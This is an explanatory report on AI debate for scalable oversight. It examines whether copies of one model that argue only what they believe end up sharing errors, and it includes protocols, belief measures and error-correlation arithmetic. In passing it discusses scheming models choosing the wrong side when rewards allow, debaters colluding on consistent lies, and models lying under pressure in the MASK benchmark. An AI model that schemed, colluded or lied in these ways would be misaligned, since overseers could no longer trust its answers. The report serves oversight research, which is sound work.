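# When copies of one model debate only what they believe: the problem of agreement

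## How AI debate works, and who chooses the answers

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system that knows more than whoever is checking its work. Two models argue over a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which of them argued better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot grade unaided. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways a weak supervisor can give a strong system accurate feedback.

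The need for debate comes from the way models are ordinarily trained. A model produces an answer, a person rates it, and the training process makes highly rated answers more likely. This works as long as the person can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues describe how it gradually breaks down. People can label a photograph themselves, so a model can learn by imitating them. They can't steer a strange simulated body through a backflip, but they can watch one and rate it. When an answer's flaws are too subtle for the rater to notice, training favors whatever looks right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study of large language models (LLMs), start from the same worry. If developers keep training with human feedback, that feedback has to stay accurate after the models have passed human experts.

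Debate is meant to fix this by having a second AI give the criticism. A judge who would never have found a flaw may still recognise it once somebody points it out. The criticism could be wrong too, so the first model gets to reply, and so on. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language post about the proposal, compares the judge to a jury that listens to expert witnesses.

### The course of a debate

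Under the 2018 rules, both debaters (the models that argue) receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. The judge reads the question, answers and statements, and names one debater the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Training rewards winning, so each debater learns to do whatever raises its chance of winning.

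Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans toward it. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither point. The debate stops when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. By then the judge has followed a single line of argument instead of reading everything about both destinations.

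In this scheme, debate is mainly a way to train the model. After training, a developer can ask for an answer without running a debate. Most experiments so far are more modest. Kenton and colleagues did no training. They prompted existing models to debate, usually for three rounds, and measured how often the judge picked the right answer. Each debater could reason privately before it spoke, and the judge saw only the finished arguments.

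### One question under five protocols

Researchers have chosen which answer a debater defends in different ways, and an invented example helps show the differences. A shopkeeper asks whether she may end her 300-page lease after two years. The model has read the lease, but the judge sees only the passages that a debater quotes. (Kenton and colleagues set up their reading-comprehension tasks this way, with a tool that showed the judge whether a quoted passage was really in the text.) A clause on page 12 lets tenants leave after two years, but a schedule on page 280 cancels that clause for this building, so the true answer is no. Here, a model's believed answer means the answer it gives when asked directly, with no side to defend. This model has overlooked the schedule, so its believed answer is yes.

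In consultancy with an assigned answer, a single model, the consultant, argues for a side chosen at random. The judge reads its case, may ask questions, and then decides. If the assigned answer is "yes", the judge hears about page 12, but if it is "no", the consultant has to look for support and may well find page 280. Kenton and colleagues ran both versions of every question. They meant this as a stand-in for the worst case of training on human feedback, where raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

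In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) describes a training procedure in which the model picks a side and justifies it, a non-expert estimates how likely that side is to be correct, and that probability becomes the model's reward. Roger argues that if true claims are easier to make convincing than false ones, even an untrusted model trained to convince will choose the true side, whatever its other goals. The judge again reads only one case. In the lease example that case is always "yes", and page 280 comes up only if the judge asks the right question. This fits Roger's description of open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes.

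In assigned debate, the protocol gives two debaters opposite answers regardless of what they believe. The judge reads both cases and each side's replies to the other. One debater now has to defend "no", so it has a reason to read as far as page 280.

In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, chooses its answer, and the other, the antagonist, gets the opposite one. The judge sees the same kind of transcript as in assigned debate, so for the lease the protagonist argues yes and the antagonist argues no. A commenter under Roger's post who had worked on debate experiments thought that in debate training, the model should do roughly the same, picking the answer it expects to convince the judge and then debating it against the next most likely one.

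In the DeepMind experiments, though, no debater in "open debate" chose its answer. Kenton and colleagues reused their assigned debates, labelling as protagonist whichever debater had been assigned the answer the model gives when asked directly. This saved many model calls, and it means the open-debate transcripts are the assigned-debate transcripts with an added label. The labelling was wrong at first, as one of the researchers acknowledged on a forum, because the code used the weak judge's direct answer instead of the stronger model's. The team later corrected the plots in its post.

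In the last protocol, which this report calls "sincere debate" and the DeepMind author called "fully open debate", each debater picks its own answer and may argue only for the one it believes. Of the five protocols, only this one can put both debaters on the same side. The two consultancies have a single speaker, and in assigned and open debate the second debater always defends the opposite of the first debater's answer. In the lease example, two copies of the model both say yes and quote page 12, and neither mentions page 280. When the debaters agree like this, the judge gets roughly an open consultancy with two consultants.

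### Identical answers in the 2018 rules

Irving and colleagues note in a parenthesis in their rules that both debaters may give the same answer, and they later describe this freedom as an advantage over courtroom argument and competitive debating. Debaters are not forced to lie, so the setup does not train a model to deceive.

The rules contain no separate procedure for debaters who give the same answer. The debaters take turns as usual, the judge still has to name one winner, and the game stays zero-sum. The suggested instruction for the judge is to reward the debater who said the most useful true thing, and two debaters who both recommend Alaska can still differ in how well they argue for it. The hope was that both would compete to tell the truth as convincingly as possible and bring up subtle points along the way.

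Even with this kind of competition, the debaters might never bring up page 280. A debater that noticed the schedule halfway through would have to give up its own answer to use it. In the vacation example, Irving and colleagues treat switching to a new answer as a loss. They don't discuss switching away from an answer that both debaters share. A judge might reward that switch, but the rules don't guarantee it.

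They considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, which would suit a debate without disagreement. They rejected it because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on. Two debaters could collude on a consistent pair of lies and both be rewarded.

The experiments in "AI safety via debate" avoided the problem of agreement. In one, the debaters saw a handwritten digit and revealed it one pixel at a time to a weak image classifier, which acted as judge. The researchers decided beforehand that one debater would be honest and the other would lie. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels, while the same judge was 59.4% accurate when shown six random pixels. The researchers also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and the agreement problem came up there on a small scale. Two players may both want to tell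 the truth, which leaves no debate to study, so they advised drawing the sides at random so that one player has to lie.

### Has anyone run fully open debate?

Kenton and colleagues list as future work letting both debaters choose their answers freely, even if they choose the same one. They think this might improve the judge's accuracy further. In the Alignment Forum thread *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger questioned the study's open-consultancy results. One of the authors replied that the team had not tried "fully open debate", that it would probably be a better comparison for open consultancy than open debate was, and that the team was aiming for such set-ups in its next project.

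The author also wrote in the reply that the debaters could pick the same side or opposite sides, "perhaps under resampling/rephrasing etc". A language model chooses its words partly at random, so running it again on the same question, or on a rephrased version, sometimes produces a different answer. The author gave no data, but resampling or rephrasing would be unnecessary if two copies of a model reliably disagreed on their own.

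Filling this gap requires new debates. The team reused old transcripts for open debate, but that can't work here because every assigned debate contains two opposite answers, and relabelling can't produce one in which the debaters agree.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest so far to sincere debate. It uses programming problems and abstract grid puzzles, and no participant has to defend a position it believes is false. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second, the critic, reads the solution and declares whether it agrees. Neither may change position afterwards, and the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. The two models can therefore end up on the same side, and both can win or both can lose. But the critic only checks the proposer's answer, whereas in sincere debate both debaters answer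 the question from scratch. A commenter on a forum post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge*, objected that the result wasn't adversarial debate and looked more like a "scaffolded grader", an automatic marker with extra machinery around it. That seems a fair description of the cases where the critic agrees.

Elasky and colleagues also tried using two independent consultants instead of one, to check whether debate's advantage came only from the extra computation. On the programming problems, debate still did better. In their account, the second consultant added more advocacy but no independent check. The same worry applies to two debaters who agree.

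*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used assigned debate, so its models argued for the right answer exactly half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) still cites the DeepMind study when it mentions debaters that choose their own position. There seems to be no published test of the symmetric version as "fully open debate", though it may have appeared under another name.

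### Why the debaters are copies

Much of this trouble would shrink if the two debaters were different models with different blind spots. But debates usually use two copies of one model, meaning two runs with the same trained weights (the numbers that fix the model's behaviour), though perhaps with different prompts or random draws. The main reason, given by Irving and colleagues, is that debate relies on the two sides being about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob is unable to refute. Identical weights make the two sides about equal. It is hard to see what else would do this for the most capable model in existence, since every other available opponent is weaker.

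The other reason to have a model debate a copy of itself is training. In self-play, a model improves by competing against itself, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. Its opponent is never hopelessly strong or weak, because the two improve together. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which they expect would make a deliberate lie trivial to discover. This would do little to expose an honest mistake. On the lease question, a copy that inspected the other debater's activations would find a sincere belief in page 12 that it shares.

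When two copies of one model may argue only for what they believe, they will usually defend the same answer, so the judge hears no case against it. If that answer is false, the debate gives neither copy a reason to look for the error.

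## What it means for a model to argue only what it believes

Sincere debate allows each debater to argue only for what it believes, so the protocol needs a way to tell what that is. This is easy in the lease example, since the model answers yes however often the shopkeeper asks. But on many other questions, a model may answer A on one run and B on the next, or answer A while giving it only a 60% chance of being right. Somebody then has to decide what counts as the model's belief.

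### Measuring the believed answer

The simplest way to measure what a model believes is to ask it the question directly, once. Kenton and colleagues did this to work out which side a consultant or protagonist would have chosen. It takes little compute, but a single answer may be due to chance.

Asking a model the same question several times helps establish what it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models each question five times and recorded the most frequent answer. They also paraphrased every question and dropped those where any model's answer changed, which left only 145 of 300. That count makes the models look less consistent than they are, because the questions were moral dilemmas and contested opinions, and a changed answer from one model was enough to remove a question. Carro,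 Mester and colleagues still call their measure relatively weak.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard for belief in *The MASK Benchmark*. To test whether models lie under pressure, they first had to find out what the models believed. They asked a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no matters, added two indirect questions. If the answers conflicted or the model didn't know, they recorded "no belief". This is a problem for sincere debate, because a debater with no belief has nothing it may argue.

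Other measures give a degree of belief. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so a researcher with access to these numbers can see how likely the model is to answer A. Anyone can also ask the model how likely A is to be true. The two figures can differ, because the first measures how likely the model is to say A, not how likely it thinks A is to be true. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether the model takes a statement to be true.

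Suppose a model answers A in 19 out of 20 samples and B in the other, but gives A a 60% chance when asked for a probability. One copy has just answered B and is about to enter a debate. Whether it may argue for B depends on how belief is measured.

| Measure | Result for this model | May this copy argue for B? |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | B for this copy, A for most others | Yes |
| Most frequent of five answers | A, except about once in 860 tries | No |
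| Three answers that must all match | A about 86% of the time, otherwise almost always "no belief" | No |
| Computed probability | 95% for A | No |
| Stated probability | 60% for A | No, though the model gives B 40% |
| Probe on activations | Could be either | Only if the probe gives B |

The first measure treats the belief as the copy's, and the next three treat it as the model's. This affects whether there is a debate. If each copy's own answer counts as its belief, two copies sincerely take opposite sides in 9.5% of debates (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If the model's most frequent answer counts as the belief, both copies believe A, and a copy that drew B has to abandon it.

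There is some evidence that individual copies of a model can have their own beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case five separate times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which reasoning the model had followed, and the rest was among answers that followed the same reasoning. So copies with identical weights can come to hold different beliefs by reasoning separately. A copy whose own reasoning led it to B seems sincere in a way that a copy that sampled B by chance does not. A protocol could tell them apart by asking again after the reasoning and treating B as the copy's belief if it keeps answering B.

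The gap between 95% and 60% in the example is also plausible. Smolin and Wilder describe how a model's yes-or-no decisions depend on its degree of belief z with the equation logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If α is 0 and β is 1, the model says yes with probability z. If α is 0 and β is about 7.3, a model with a belief of 60% says yes 95% of the time. In their data, stronger models came closer to switching abruptly at a threshold, which corresponds to a large β. A strong model that almost always gives the same answer may therefore be much less sure of it than that frequency suggests.

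### How stable these beliefs are

All of this assumes that the measures pick up more than noise. To test that, Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, predicting social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them. They asked for 16 outputs per case, including probabilities, plain decisions and bets at various odds. They then inferred a single number per case from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of the number inferred from all the other outputs. Weaker models were less coherent, and often more reluctant to act when the prompt described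 the action as a bet.

Asking a strong model for a probability is therefore a decent way to measure its belief, but rewording the question can still change the answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tests models on carefully checked paraphrases, with random sampling switched off. Models often got the original question right and a paraphrase wrong, or the other way round. With sampling off, repeated runs of the same prompt should all give the same answer, so a researcher who took the most frequent answer would mistake it for a stable belief. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports a similar weakness in computed probabilities, which correlated below 0.2 across paraphrases in every model but one. The models included small, old ones such as Dolly, so this result may not apply to current systems.

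Stability also varies by subject. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal representations of 12 models to estimate how well a belief persists as the surrounding information changes. The median score was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for what medicines treat. Among beliefs that a model held with equal probability, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of model-subject combinations. Debate against an opponent is a repeated challenge, so a debater might stop believing the answer it started with, but two copies that agree will hardly challenge each other.

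A strong model does seem to have something stable to measure when the question is clear and factual. Ren and colleagues likewise found that larger models pass the study's consistency checks more often. But consistency doesn't make a belief true. The model that overlooked page 280 could pass all of these tests. It would answer yes however the question was phrased, state a high probability, and accept a bet on its answer.

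### Instructions, filters and rewards

A protocol that can measure belief must still get debaters to argue what they believe, and telling them to may not be enough. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest to prompts that pressed two Llama 2 models to lie, honesty scores rose by 12.2% and 8.8%, but both models still lied often. Without such an instruction, none of the leading models they reported on was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. Still, a debater that is supposed to win has a reason to ignore the instruction, and models often switch to whichever side the judge seems to favour.

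Kenton and colleagues instead filtered the transcripts. They had run two consultancies on each question, and they kept the one in which the assigned side matched the model's direct answer. This method doesn't depend on the model following an instruction to be honest, but it checks only which side the consultant argued. The filter will keep a transcript in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes but invents a supporting fact.

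The remaining option is to reward sincerity during training. Irving and colleagues had given up on rewarding honesty directly because they had no definition of it. Fabien Roger avoids the need for one by rewarding the model for how convincing the judge finds its case, and argues that this will lead to the truth.

### Roger's argument for letting the model choose

The argument in *Open consultancy* is about a model that knows more than its judge and may be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. Let c be the convincingness of the best case this model can make for the correct answer, and w the convincingness of its best case for the wrong one. The premises are roughly these:

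1. The model's reward is the probability that the judge gives to the side it picked.
2. Training works, so the model ends up doing whatever earns the most reward, even if it has other goals.
3. The model knows c and w.
4. On the question at hand, c is greater than w.

The model therefore picks the correct answer. After training, nobody has to read its argument, because Roger would take the side it picks as the final answer.

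None of these premises involves belief. Training rewards the model for being convincing, so if it could argue better for something it disbelieved, training would push it to do so. The model ends up arguing for what it believes only if it knows the truth and the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood.

Roger grants that the second premise can fail. A model might never try its best arguments during training, so training couldn't reinforce them. Or a few bad answers might cause a catastrophe before training corrects the behaviour. He points out that debate has the same weaknesses.

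The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of cases for correct answers and 60% of cases for wrong ones. Ordinary consultancy, which assigns sides at random, gets 55% of questions right (half of 70% plus half of 40%), while the open consultant picks the correct side every time. If we swap the two acceptance rates, ordinary consultancy drops to 45%, and the open consultant picks the wrong side every time. In that case, better training makes the problem worse because it brings the model closer to what the judge rewards.

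If c and w are equal, the reward favours neither side, and a scheming model can choose the wrong one whenever that suits it. Ordinary consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger answers in *Open consultancy* that anyone who knew c and w were equal for a question should have tossed a coin instead of consulting an AI. That's true, but people often won't know whether they are equal.

The post also gives three toy models to show that open consultancy can do better than debate, or at least involve reasoning that debate discourages. In the first, convincingness is noisy. The correct case scores ε on average and the wrong one −ε, with a standard deviation σ that is much larger than ε. A debate compares one draw of each, so the correct side wins only slightly more than half the time, or about 56% if ε is a tenth of σ. The open consultant can't predict the noise, so its best policy is always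 to argue for the side with the higher average, and it is always right. Roger calls the assumptions somewhat unrealistic, including the assumption that hearing the two cases side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is.

The second toy model has a judge who reads only Spanish and experts who don't know this. The experts quote from a large collection of texts, very few of them in Spanish. The judge can't follow most of the quotes, so debate accuracy stays near 50%. The open consultant argues for the true side every time, in case the judge understands the quote.

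In the third, the answer depends on a long calculation whose result is hard to predict. A debater with an assigned side takes a risk by calculating in front of the judge, because half the time the result will favour the opponent. An open consultant can calculate first and then choose its side.

In all three cases the expert knows the correct answer or can work it out. In the noisy model, an expert that has the two sides mixed up will choose the wrong one every time, while debate still gets 56%, provided the debater on the true side argues as well as before. The lease question is similar. The model missed page 280, so it has a convincing clause to quote for "yes" and hardly any argument for "no". For this model w is greater than c, even though an expert who had found the schedule could persuade the judge in one sentence.

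### Khan's objection

Akbir Khan, a debate researcher who had commented on Roger's draft, objected that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. The same argument may convince a judge when a lone consultant makes it and fail when an opponent can answer it. Khan gives the example of the square root of 3 in a comment under *Open consultancy*. An expert can write a plausible argument that it is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who isn't a mathematician might accept either one alone, but in a debate the judge has to choose between them.

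In Khan's notation, c and w are the convincingness scores of the right and wrong sides. In a debate the judge divides its confidence between the two sides, so c and w add up to 1. In consultancy they don't have to, and a judge could give 90% to each. Khan sees no reason to expect c to be greater than w there. Debate helps because each expert can attack the other's argument, which Khan thinks matters most when the judge lacks expertise. The fixed sum alone isn't enough, since a judge could still give 90% to the wrong side. When the main worry is scheming, Khan accepts open consultancy as a better baseline than the usual kind.

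Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably do worse than debate for very smart AIs, largely because the exchange between arguments is often important. He thought when and for which tasks this starts to matter was an empirical question.

The evidence so far is mixed. Roger's post cites an earlier experiment in which consultants were much more convincing when they argued for the correct side, even after the researchers selected for persuasive arguments. Kenton and colleagues found that every debater model did better when it argued for the correct answer. But they measured this in one-round debates, where the judge saw both cases, so their result doesn't answer Khan's point about lone experts.

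Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive, in both debate and consultancy, when they argued for what they believed. Their questions had no agreed right answers, so the finding is little evidence about whether true answers are easier to argue for. The judge may also have shared the models' views. It picked the same side of a question regardless of who was arguing in 77.7% of consultancy judgments and about 85% of debate judgments. When a different model compared individual arguments without knowing what the models that wrote them believed, it rated the ones that went against the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant. Still, if belief does make a model more persuasive, rewarding persuasion would produce debaters that argue for what they believe, even when they are wrong.

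The open-consultancy results of Kenton and colleagues show why that is a problem. The weak judges were accurate when the consultant had chosen the right answer. When it had chosen a wrong one, they did badly, even worse than when the protocol had assigned it a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. In the forum discussion of the study, Roger wrote that he wasn't surprised, since he sees open consultancy as a way to extract beliefs, not to catch mistakes. He most wanted to see an experiment that trains a consultant to be as convincing as possible and tests whether it learns to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong. Kenton and colleagues did no training, so their results can't settle this.

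### Lying and being mistaken

Ren and colleagues distinguish lying from being inaccurate. A model lies if it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending somebody to accept the statement as true. It is inaccurate if the belief itself is false. The model in the lease example is honest but inaccurate. A debater that believed yes but argued no in order to win would be insincere, though it would be arguing for the right answer. Sincere debate forbids this second debater, even though it is the one that might find page 280.

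The two faults also change differently with scale. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A method that exposes lies also doesn't necessarily expose mistakes. After GPT-4o answered under pressure, the researchers took the pressure off and asked whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched their own labels in 83.6% of cases. The lease model, if asked the same question, would sincerely say that it had told the truth.

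Debate relies on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Carro and colleagues point out that this gives little protection against a debater that sincerely believes a false answer, since the debater could argue for that answer as effectively as its opponent argues for the truth. If both debaters argue only what they believe, they may share the false belief, and then neither would argue for the truth.

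Such mistakes aren't rare. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the side that matched the model's direct answer was correct on 88% of reading-comprehension questions, 84% of questions without a source text, and 71% of questions with images. A perfectly sincere consultant would have argued for a false answer on the rest.

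## How often copies agree, and how often they agree on a falsehood

Kenton and colleagues measured error rates from one direct answer per question, so their results don't show how often a second copy would have made the same mistake. Two models can be equally accurate and still differ greatly in how often their copies agree on a falsehood, because that also depends on whether the errors recur on the same questions.

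### Both right, both wrong, or contested

Each question in a set has two possible answers, one of them true, and q is the chance that one copy of the model answers that question correctly. Two copies run separately and answer independently, without seeing each other's answers. If q is 0.9, both copies are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. They disagree in the remaining 18% of cases, and the question is then contested.

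Let E[ ] stand for the average over all questions in the set. The shares are then:

- both right: E[q²]
- both wrong: E[(1 − q)²]
- contested: 2E[q(1 − q)], where the 2 is there because either copy may be the one that is right

With only two possible answers, two wrong copies must give the same one, so E[(1 − q)²] is how often both copies believe the same false answer. With more than two, wrong copies might pick different false answers, and the judge would hear a debate in which neither copy defends the true one.

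The model's accuracy, a, is the average of q. The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance, which measures how widely the quantity varies. The quantity here is 1 − q. Its average is 1 − a, and its variance is the same as that of q, so

E[(1 − q)²] = (1 − a)² + Var(q).

The term (1 − a)² is the product of the two copies' error rates. Whenever the model finds some questions harder than others, this product is lower than the both-wrong share by Var(q). The both-right share is likewise a² + Var(q), and the contested share is the remainder, 2a(1 − a) − 2Var(q).

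Independent copies share more errors than multiplication predicts because, although their random draws are independent, both face the same question with the same q. When one copy gets a question wrong, that is evidence that q is low, so the other copy has probably got it wrong too.

### Two models with 80% accuracy

If a uniform model has a q (the chance that a copy is right) of 0.8 on every question, two copies are both right on 64% of questions, both wrong on 4%, and disagree on 32%. If an all-or-nothing model has a q of 1 on 80% of questions and 0 on the rest, two copies are both right on 80%, both wrong on 20%, and never disagree.

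A benchmark that asks each question once would give both models the same score, but they would behave differently in sincere debate. Out of every 100 questions, one copy of the uniform model gets 20 wrong, and the other copy opposes it on 16 of those. The two copies agree on 68 questions and are wrong on 4 of them, or about 6%. A copy of the all-or-nothing model also gets 20 wrong, but the other copy never opposes it, so 20% of their agreed answers are wrong.

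The variance of q is 0 for the uniform model and 0.16 for the all-or-nothing model. No model with 80% accuracy can have a higher variance than 0.16, because the maximum is a(1 − a). Dividing by that maximum gives a scale for comparing real models:

r = Var(q) / (a(1 − a)).

This is the correlation between the two copies' errors. It is 0 for the uniform model and 1 for the all-or-nothing model.

### The 1,000-question example

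A real set of questions would probably mix easy ones, ones that reliably mislead the model, and ones where it guesses. The example below, whose numbers are invented, has 750 familiar questions (q = 0.98), 150 on which the model holds a common misconception (q = 0.05), and 100 on which it guesses (q = 0.5). The table gives the expected number of questions with each outcome, rounded to one decimal place.

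| Group | Questions | q | Both right | Both wrong | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 750 | 0.98 | 720.3 | 0.3 | 29.4 |
| Misconception | 150 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 135.4 | 14.3 |
| Toss-up | 100 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.793 on average | 745.7 | 160.7 | 93.7 |

The model's accuracy is 79.3%, close to that of the two imaginary models. Its copies agree on about 906 questions. They are right on 746 of these and wrong on 161, so an agreed answer is wrong 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.8% for a single copy's answer. Agreement is evidence that an answer is true, but here it lowers the risk of error by only three percentage points.

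One copy makes about 208 errors. The second copy repeats 161 of them and gives the true answer on the other 47, so in sincere debate the judge hears the true answer defended against fewer than a quarter of the first copy's errors. If the copies' errors were independent, they would be expected to share only 43.

The misconceptions make up 15% of the questions but 84% of the shared errors. The lease question belongs in this group because nearly every copy would overlook page 280. More than half of the contested questions are toss-ups, where the model has no settled belief. So most disagreement between copies occurs where the model is already unsure, and the copies usually agree when it is confidently wrong. The correlation r for the whole set is 0.72, which is closer to the all-or-nothing model than to the uniform one.

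### Which of the two do real models resemble?

Measuring agreement between copies takes many samples per question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used about 1,000 answers to each question from each model on MATH500, a set of math problems. Wang wanted better error bars on benchmark scores, but the method also suits copies in a debate. A score that is either right or wrong has a variance of a(1 − a). Wang splits this variance into Var(q), which comes from some questions being harder than others, and E[q(1 − q)], which comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs. Var(q) is the extra share of shared errors, and twice E[q(1 − q)] is the contested share. At a given accuracy, a model with fewer shared errors must have more contested questions.

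Wang reports that the values of q fit a beta distribution with parameters a and 1 − a fairly well. For a model with 80% accuracy, this distribution is U-shaped, with many questions near 0 or 1 and fewer in between. Its variance is exactly half the maximum, so r is 0.5. Two copies of such a model would therefore both be right on 72% of questions, both be wrong on 12% and contest 16%. These figures are halfway between those for the uniform model and those for the all-or-nothing model.

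The 1,000-question example somewhat overstates the number of shared errors, since a model with the same accuracy and Wang's curve would have about 125, not 161. Many of Wang's tasks also allow more than two answers, so two failed attempts may give different wrong answers. But the split between variation across runs and differences between questions depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the variation between runs dominated at a temperature of 0.8, while the differences between questions dominated at 0.2. (Wang measured this for differences between pairs of models, but the variation between runs is the sum of what each model contributes.) Copies sampled at a low temperature should therefore disagree less.

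Copies of a stronger model may also be more likely to all be correct or all make the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's default answer to each question and then drew 15 random samples. They called an error self-consistent if the default answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so. The larger models made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of those mistakes were ones that nearly every copy would make.

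The test is strict. A copy that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time has only a 46% chance of giving it 15 times in a row (0.95 to the power of 15). Fewer than half of the 150 misconceptions in the 1,000-question example would therefore count as self-consistent errors, even though two copies would both give the same wrong answer on about 90% of them. The models are small and now old, and Tan and colleagues sampled at a fairly low temperature of 0.5, which makes repetition more likely.

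The abrupt switching that Smolin and Wilder saw in stronger models supports the same conclusion, since a model that switches abruptly has a q close to 0 or 1 on most questions.

Real models seem to lie between the uniform model and the all-or-nothing model. The errors that remain in strong models are probably more like those of the all-or-nothing model. This is an inference from studies done for other purposes. A direct test would sample a current model many times on the same two-answer questions that its copies then debate.

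### Replacing a copy with a different model

If the debaters are different models, each has its own chance of answering a question correctly. Call these chances q₁ and q₂, and the models' accuracies a₁ and a₂. The share of questions that both get wrong becomes

(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) + Cov(q₁, q₂),

where the covariance is high if the two models find the same questions hard. For two models with equally variable q, the covariance can't exceed the variance of either one. Two copies reach that maximum, so no other partner with the same accuracy and the same spread of q would share more of a model's errors. In an idealized theory, Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, similarly derives that debate between two models with identical knowledge can do no better than one of them alone.

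Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, held the debate protocol fixed and varied only the members. One committee consisted of three instances of GPT-5.6 Terra. Another combined Terra with Luna and Sol, two other models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The third combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba and Inkling from Thinking Machines. Each member first worked alone, answering 50 survey questions on political and social issues. The members then replied to each other, in pairs or all three together, and labeled how far they agreed with the message they were answering. As in sincere debate, no member had an assigned side, but there was no judge to persuade.

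Some turns included an instruction about tone. A hostile instruction told the member to stress-test every position and not to agree just to be agreeable. The table gives the percentage of replies with a given label.

| Committee | Strongly agree, no tone instruction, pairs | Strongly agree, no tone instruction, three members | Strongly agree, hostile, pairs | Leaning disagree, hostile, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
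| Three copies of Terra | 87.3% | 92.4% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| Luna, Terra, Sol | 69.7% | 76.3% | 19.3% | 23.0% |
| Terra, Qwen, Inkling | 66.7% | 64.7% | 9.7% | 43.7% |

Copies of one model agreed more often than related models or models from different developers. In pairs, switching from copies to related models caused most of the drop in agreement, and switching to models from different developers lowered it only a little further. Using different developers made more difference under hostile instructions. The copies then mostly retreated to "leaning agree", which was the label on 71.3% of their replies, while members of the mixed committee leaned toward disagreement far more often.

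The labels seem sincere. A judge model from outside all the families, which couldn't see the labels, also read at least 97.5% of the "strongly agree" replies as strong agreement. But the exchanges rarely changed anyone's answer. In pairs, members switched options in only 4% to 5% of turn-to-turn comparisons, whatever the committee. If two copies start with the same answer, discussion is therefore unlikely to make them disagree.

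Qian's numbers can't measure how often the committees agreed on a falsehood, because survey questions about opinions have no correct answer. Measuring shared errors requires questions with known answers. The labels also describe agreement with a message, and two members may share an answer but disagree about the reasons for it.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how strongly errors correlate among 15 models from nine developers. On a mixture of four fairly easy benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Models from different families therefore share nearly as many errors as models from the same family.

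For two copies, Chen's correlation is the same quantity as r, so these figures can be restated in terms of the 1,000-question example. The next table does this for two debaters who are each 79.3% accurate.

| Pair of debaters | Correlation of errors | Both wrong, out of 1,000 | Contested, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models with unrelated errors | 0 | 43 | 329 |
| Chen's pairs from different families | 0.38 to 0.46 | 106 to 119 | 178 to 204 |
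| Chen's pairs from one family | 0.40 to 0.53 | 109 to 130 | 155 to 197 |
| Two copies on Wang's curve | 0.50 | 125 | 164 |
| Two copies in the 1,000-question example | 0.72 | 161 | 94 |

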